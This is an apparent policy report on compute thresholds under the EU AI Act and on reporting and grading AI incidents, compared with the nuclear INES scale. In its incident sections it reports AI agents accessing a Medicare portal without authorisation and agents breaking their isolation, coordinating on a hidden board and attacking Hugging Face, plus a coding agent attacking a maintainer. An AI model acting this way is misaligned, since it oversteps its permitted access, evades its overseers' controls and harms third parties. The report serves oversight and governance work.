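When EU lawmakers agreed on the threshold in December 2023, very few models were above it. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> (90% intervals). It also forecasts that more models will cross each threshold every year than the year before, because the largest developers keep increasing their compute and others follow.

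A regulator could handle three hundred notices over several years without much difficulty if each were a short form, but three hundred full risk assessments would be a great burden, particularly if many concerned models that were no longer close to the best.

### A first filter

Developers know a model's training compute early, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives further reasons to use it as a first filter: it costs little to measure, outsiders can in principle check it, and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts most small developers. Heim and Koessler would use compute to select the models that deserve closer scrutiny, and other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need.

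In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concluded that compute thresholds as governments had designed them were likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, that many small models already outperform much larger, older ones, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No deployed model was then above the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, so she noted that the rule addressed only the danger governments expected from future models and not harm from existing ones.

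Neither paper supports using compute alone to decide how a developer must protect the public, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hooker's evidence is a strong objection to the European rule's automatic duties, but a weaker objection to requiring developers to send a short notice that leads to closer review.

They disagree mainly about the models that a filter lets through. A regulator that looks only above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP will miss a dangerous model below it. One argument for the filter is that a new ability will usually appear first in a very large model. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that first appears at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about two years to reach models at 10<sup>25</sup>, and regulators can use that time to prepare. This works only if someone finds the ability in the large model and tells regulators. It also fails for specialised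 models, such as those trained on biological data, which may be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained on biological data.

### Which way to move the threshold

Almost everyone agrees that a fixed threshold will go out of date, but whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to catch any model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as methods improve. If it is to catch only the leading models, the threshold should rise as they grow. Epoch estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At fourfold growth, a regulator tracking the leading models would multiply the threshold by 64 over three years. A regulator tracking a fixed ability would instead divide it by 27 over the same period, at the rate of improvement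 used here.

The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is a reason to raise the compute threshold, because it covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this level is not fixed. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had backed a revision. The Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it.

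LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. Reviewing the threshold without working on the criteria would be a mistake, because a higher threshold would leave more models that the Commission could reach only by designating them, and it needs clear criteria for doing that.

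One alternative is a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Hooker suggests a percentile threshold, which would cover a fixed share of the models that developers release in a given period.

Relative thresholds keep a regulator's workload manageable, but developers planning a run can't be sure what the threshold will be. If the largest model used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the factor-of-ten rule sets the threshold at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If one company then trains a model with ten times as much compute, the threshold rises to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and rivals' models that were well above the old threshold are no longer covered, although they are as dangerous as before. A regulator could reduce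 both problems by publishing the threshold once a year and by keeping models on its list until a test shows that they no longer need monitoring.

The threshold could also use effective compute, which adjusts the compute figure for better methods, as Google DeepMind's early testing schedule did. Effective compute tracks a model's ability more closely, but the developer would have to estimate how much its own unpublished methods had improved, and it would have a reason to underestimate.

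### Stopping just below

No developer is publicly known to have held a training run just under 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to avoid a rule, although a company could avoid duties it finds expensive by slightly cutting its training data. This incentive is probably weak for the leading laboratories, because their largest models are far above the European threshold and they would lose customers by staying under it. It is stronger for a company whose best model would be only slightly over.

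Economists detect this sort of behaviour among taxpayers by looking for an unusual number of incomes just below a tax threshold. The same test for compute would look for a cluster of models between about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Outsiders can't yet run this test, because many developers keep their figures secret and independent estimates are too rough. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that even at the much lower level of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, Epoch could identify 201 models above it in July 2025 and list another 126 only as possibly above it. The Commission could run the test if it also collected estimates from developers of models slightly below the threshold, for example all models above 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

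## Reporting AI incidents and grading their severity

Compute thresholds can alert regulators to a model before anyone has used it. Governments also need to know when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it, but the first account of an incident can be as unreliable as the first estimate of an earthquake's magnitude. The nuclear industry has graded its incidents on a public scale since 1990, and the scale's use at Fukushima in 2011 shows why severity grades are poorly suited to triggering alerts.

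### The nuclear event scale

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels, each intended to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | What it covers, or an example |
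|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened safeguards only |
| 2 | Incident | More seriously weakened safeguards, or limited harm |
| 3 | Serious incident | As level 2, but worse |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |

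Officials rate an event on its effects on people and the environment, on damage to the barriers that hold radiation inside a plant, and on how much it weakened the layers of safeguards meant to stop a fault from becoming an accident. The event's final rating is the highest of the three. An event that only weakened safeguards can reach level 3 at most. At the accident levels, the rating for people and the environment depends on how much radioactive material escaped, because a quick evacuation can keep radiation doses low even after a very bad accident.

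Reporting is voluntary, but the IAEA encourages countries to report events at level 2 or above, and any others that attract international interest, within 24 hours if possible. If the facts are unclear, officials should give a provisional rating and explain any later change. When a large release is possible but hasn't happened, the provisional rating will probably reflect only what has happened so far, so it can be low when people most need to leave.

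The IAEA's *The INES Scale* warns against using the rating to decide on emergency measures. Those decisions also depend on the weather, how many people live nearby and whether they can evacuate, none of which are part of the scale. Governments warn one another of dangerous radioactive releases under a separate treaty from 1986.

### Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The next day, Japan's regulator rated the accident at one reactor level 4 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Dalton (2011), in *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, reports that the regulator provisionally raised its rating to level 5 on 18 March. The regulator raised it to level 7 on 12 April.

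The final step followed new estimates of the radioactive material released. INES converts every substance into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, and each unit of caesium-137 counts as about 40 units of iodine. From the regulator's figures in METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a notice from the economy ministry, the total in becquerels, the unit of radioactivity, was

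1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> + 40 × 6.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>

Level 7 begins at several times 10<sup>16</sup>. A second government body estimated 6.3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, 70% higher than the first estimate, but the disagreement didn't affect the level because both figures were far above the threshold.

NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7* reports that the regulator also began treating three reactors as one event, after rating them separately at level 5. Combining three similar releases at most triples the total, and each level represents a factor of about ten, so this could explain one extra level but not two. Conditions at the plant had not suddenly become worse, and Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the higher rating to new data on the release.

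The government ordered people within 20 km of the Fukushima plant to leave on 12 March, a month before the accident was rated level 7. If it had tied evacuation to the rating, those people would have stayed through the worst of the release. The scale also has a ceiling, as quick estimates of earthquake magnitude do, so Chernobyl has the same rating as Fukushima even though it released roughly ten times as much radioactive material.

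### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

AI has no official equivalent of INES, the international scale for rating nuclear events, but some developers already have to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. California's SB 53 has also required incident reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027.

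| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts when | Deadline | Recipient | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer learns its model was involved | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | At least every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | Same | Same |
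| EU Code | A death | Same | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Same | 15 days | Same | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The developer discovers it | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Optional |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | Optional |
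| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incident | The developer determines that it occurred | 72 hours | New York State | Largely as in SB 53 |

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
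- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the text of the RAISE Act as nearly identical to SB 53. The main difference for reporting is the RAISE Act's shorter deadline, which the governor's office described as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident occurred. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also started the clock when a developer had facts sufficient for a reasonable belief. If a company has those facts on the 1st of the month and takes three weeks to confirm the incident, the report is due on about the 4th if reasonable belief starts the clock, but on about the 25th if only a determination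 does. The International Health Regulations similarly allow later reporting when a government is slow to assess an outbreak.

The EU Code handles poor early information best. It requires a quick first report followed by regular updates, so a developer can notify the AI Office before understanding what happened. It also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes early notice less risky for the developer. California allows 15 days to report, which gives a developer time to investigate, but for an incident that could recur soon, a two-line notice within a day would be more useful than a full account two weeks later.

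### The Medicare portal

In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had probed American government websites during the summer. In one case, they accessed a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June. OpenAI knew of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

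The next table applies the rules to this case. It gives the deadline for the earliest and latest possible dates of discovery in August.

| Rule | Was the trigger met? | If discovered on 1 August | If discovered on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, 5 days | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September |
| SB 53, 15 days | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | Not in force, and probably not | 4 August | 3 September |

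The EU Code's five-day deadline applied only if the breach was serious and European law covered the model. The law may not have covered it, because the portal was American and a developer may use a model internally before offering it in Europe. If the deadline did apply, a notice on 10 September would have been too late, regardless of the date of discovery.

Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a computer system is reportable only if it led to death, injury or very large losses, or if the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. For deception, the law also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. Intent and deception are hard to establish from an agent's records. If the incident qualified, a notice on 10 September would have met the 15-day deadline only if OpenAI discovered the incident on or after 26 August. Telling the federal government would not have satisfied a duty to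 tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference if the incident didn't meet the definition. Lawmakers who want such cases reported need to broaden the definition before they shorten the deadline. INES is a model for this because an event that caused no harm can still be rated level 3 if important safeguards failed.

None of these reporting periods would have started before August. At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI learned of the access, so even a rule requiring notice within an hour of discovery could have brought the warning forward by at most 40 days. A developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time under all three rules. To counter this, lawmakers could also require developers to check their agents' records at fixed intervals.

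The organisation whose system an agent entered is also not among the recipients. It is best placed to find out what the agent saw or changed, and it may need to act first.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked on 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

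The reporting periods would have started on 20 July, four days after the victim made the attack public. If the triggers applied, reports would have been due on 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August under SB 53. The deadline would have been 23 July under the RAISE Act, had it been in force.

The EU trigger for a serious cybersecurity breach fits this case well, if the law covered the models. In California, the case depends on whether the agents used deception. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This could count as getting around OpenAI's controls. California exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but this test measured hacking ability, so the exemption may not apply. A lawyer could still argue that the agents broke their isolation without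 deceiving anyone.

Hugging Face could see the damage before OpenAI knew who had caused it, so a reporting system that also accepted notices from victims could have started four days earlier. WHO can similarly act on reports from newspapers and foreign laboratories. A regulator that heard about both the Medicare and Hugging Face cases could also have asked whether they had a common cause, even if neither met California's definition by itself.

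### Testing the criteria on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well reporting criteria work on actual events. They drew up their own criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, based on rules from health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields. From 27 candidates they chose eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

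1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often are?
3. Did a model assist with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to immediate escalation.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others, so that assessors should treat them as a group?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
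6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Is there permanent damage with effects across borders?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

The criteria determine whether to escalate an incident, send a lower-level alert or discard it. Gomez and colleagues examined what evidence was available at different times in ten incidents and at what point the criteria would have triggered a response. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

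| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Users create sexual deepfakes with Grok | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-made propaganda | Escalate |
| A propaganda network plants false stories in AI training data | Escalate |
| An agent platform exposes its database | Alert |
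| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert |
| Police stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli military uses AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later attacks a school | Discard |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents where AI's role was clear, such as the espionage, and less well on many small harms. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. One image might rate level 2 or 3, so the case escalated only after the assessors grouped the images under the fourth criterion. Even then, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm by the scale's numerical descriptions. Both cases escalated only because assessors judged the combined harm, and the published scale gives no method for doing so.

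In the discarded ricin case, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. This is a reasonable ground for not escalating, but early reports of serious incidents will often lack that confirmation, and an assessor who discards them may never learn whether AI played a part. Marking them "pending", with a date for review, would be safer. The school attack was discarded at the first question because AI did not cause it. But if, as alleged, OpenAI had flagged the user's violent conversations and did not report them, a warning was missed. Such cases may need a separate rule on when companies must alert the police.

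Gomez and colleagues conclude that current laws are likely to miss several kinds of incident. Most triggers in SB 53 and the AI Act require confirmed harm, but a developer may see its model help someone design a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The researchers would require companies to report a short list of events whether or not harm has followed, as health rules do for smallpox. Their criticism applies less to the EU Code, which lists theft of a model's weights among the serious cybersecurity breaches that companies must report within five days.

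They also recommend grouping related incidents and considering who is affected when rating severity, because a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone with psychosis. They recommend replacing vague terms with measurable ones. For example, the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms classify a computer failure partly by whether it affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, or costs more than €100,000.

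For ongoing harm, such as psychological harm among chatbot users, one proposal would have regulators watch for abnormal changes in its rate. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A constant alert for this group would be useless, but an unusual rise would deserve attention. This method works well when counts are large. In a random sample of a million users, 0.07% is 700 people, and chance variation has a standard deviation of about 26, so a count of 850 would be strong evidence of a change. But a regulator that normally hears of four serious incidents a quarter will hear of eight or more by chance in about one quarter out of twenty.

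A monitoring rule also needs a fixed baseline. If the rate rises by 5% every quarter and the regulator compares each quarter only with the last, the increase may never look abnormal, even though the rate will be 80% higher after three years. But setting the baseline at today's level would count existing harm as normal. Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on definitions of harm and collect comparable data before anyone sets a threshold.

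Their test has a large gap because all ten incidents were notable enough to attract attention, and the sample includes no ordinary faults or mistaken reports. The test can identify misses but cannot measure how many false alarms the criteria would produce in daily use. The researchers also wrote the criteria and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different conclusions. A useful next test would give several independent groups a few hundred reports, most of them minor, and compare their decisions.

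### China's graded emergency response

China treats AI incidents as part of its general system for emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which Zhang and colleagues describe. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into four phases:

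- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction.

Under the guidelines, providers should prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly on problems, and review their response afterwards. Providers that do this already have a plan when they detect an incident, which is an advantage over a reporting law. But the guidelines are not binding, and they cover many concerns besides catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and security. They recommend requiring both tests for catastrophic risks and safety frameworks like those of Western developers.

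A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" as early warnings, which call for more safeguards and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release. This separates notification from action. However, a survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

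In 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Because of this hazard, regulators restricted the agent's use at government agencies and state-owned enterprises without waiting for a severe incident. A system based only on confirmed harm could not have acted this early. The case was easy because the state could order its own offices to stop using the program.

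### A public scale of AI risk

INES grades past events, whereas the Torino Scale grades possible future asteroid impacts. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) proposes a scale like Torino's for dangers to humanity as a whole. Each colour represents a range of probabilities of human extinction within 100 years and a level of preventive effort.

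| Colour | Probability | Effort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and programmes | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes and public investment | Supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb | Nuclear war |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and strict state control | AI |
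| Purple | Imminent | An economy on a war footing | A crisis about to become a world war |

Turchin and Denkenberger recognise that nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. In an online summary, they explain that the colour given to a risk can then stand for the effort that experts think necessary. They argue that the right effort often depends little on the exact probability. In their example, an asteroid with a 5% chance of impact would call for nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance.

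This works when both figures are well above the level at which action is worthwhile. But under the cost–loss rule, a step that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents is justified at a probability of 25% and not at 5%. Replacing the probability with a level of effort also hides why experts disagree. One expert may choose red because she thinks catastrophe is likely, and another because he thinks it is unlikely but cheap to prevent. New evidence about the probability should change the first expert's mind much more than the second's. Experts who choose between tax incentives and rationing are also making decisions that belong to elected governments, an objection Papale raised to volcanic alert levels.

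The colour can also hide differences between estimates in the proposal. The paper gives AI as its example of red, which means at least 10%, but another of its tables puts unaligned AI at 1–10%. The scale allows adjustments for severity and urgency, so a reader who sees only "red" can't tell which estimate the experts hold, and no one could later check whether the rating was calibrated.

Tommaso Dorigo, a physicist, suggested a different AI version of the Torino Scale on the website Science 2.0. He sorts threats into five bands of likelihood, from below 0.01% to above 50%, and three levels of severity, then scores each threat from 0 to 10. An existential threat scores 10 if its probability is above 0.01%, and 9 if it is lower. The estimate for such a threat could therefore fall from 50% to 0.02% without changing the score. By comparison, asteroid 2024 YR4 rose to level 3 on the original Torino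 Scale and returned to 0 within weeks.

Dorigo calls his likelihoods arbitrary and says the scores cannot justify decisions such as where to spend money. He offers the scale as a way to start a discussion, and it may be good for that. It would fail as an alert because the score stays at 9 or 10 whatever happens, so it wouldn't show when the danger had changed.

Broad ranges of probability would keep more of the information. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method adapted from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace how a system could cause harm, estimate likelihood and severity to within ranges such as a factor of ten, and write down their assumptions so that an outsider can dispute a particular step. The ranges soon become very wide, though. If a path to disaster has three steps and the probability of each is known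 only to within a factor of ten, the combined probability can vary by a factor of 1,000. Such a range could span almost any notification threshold, but it would at least show how uncertain the experts are.

For now, governments would do better to grade the severity of AI incidents that have occurred than to publish a colour for AI risk in general, because forecasters cannot yet test the probabilities behind such a colour. They would publish a provisional grade for each incident and date any revisions. The scale would have to cover malicious use, unlike INES, which excludes deliberate attacks.

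### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, have begun to set up a way to warn each other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

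A channel between governments for reporting AI incidents needs an agreed trigger to be useful in a crisis. A government may hesitate to report an incident that reveals what its country's most advanced models can do, and without a trigger it can decide each time that the incident was not serious enough to report. Harm or intrusion across a border would be a good first trigger, because the other government may detect the incident anyway and mistake it for a deliberate attack.

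Notification should not require certainty about who was responsible. OpenAI did not find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, those nine days would have been the most dangerous. An early message that an American AI system might be involved, with a promise of an update the next day, could have reached Beijing before officials there decided how to respond.
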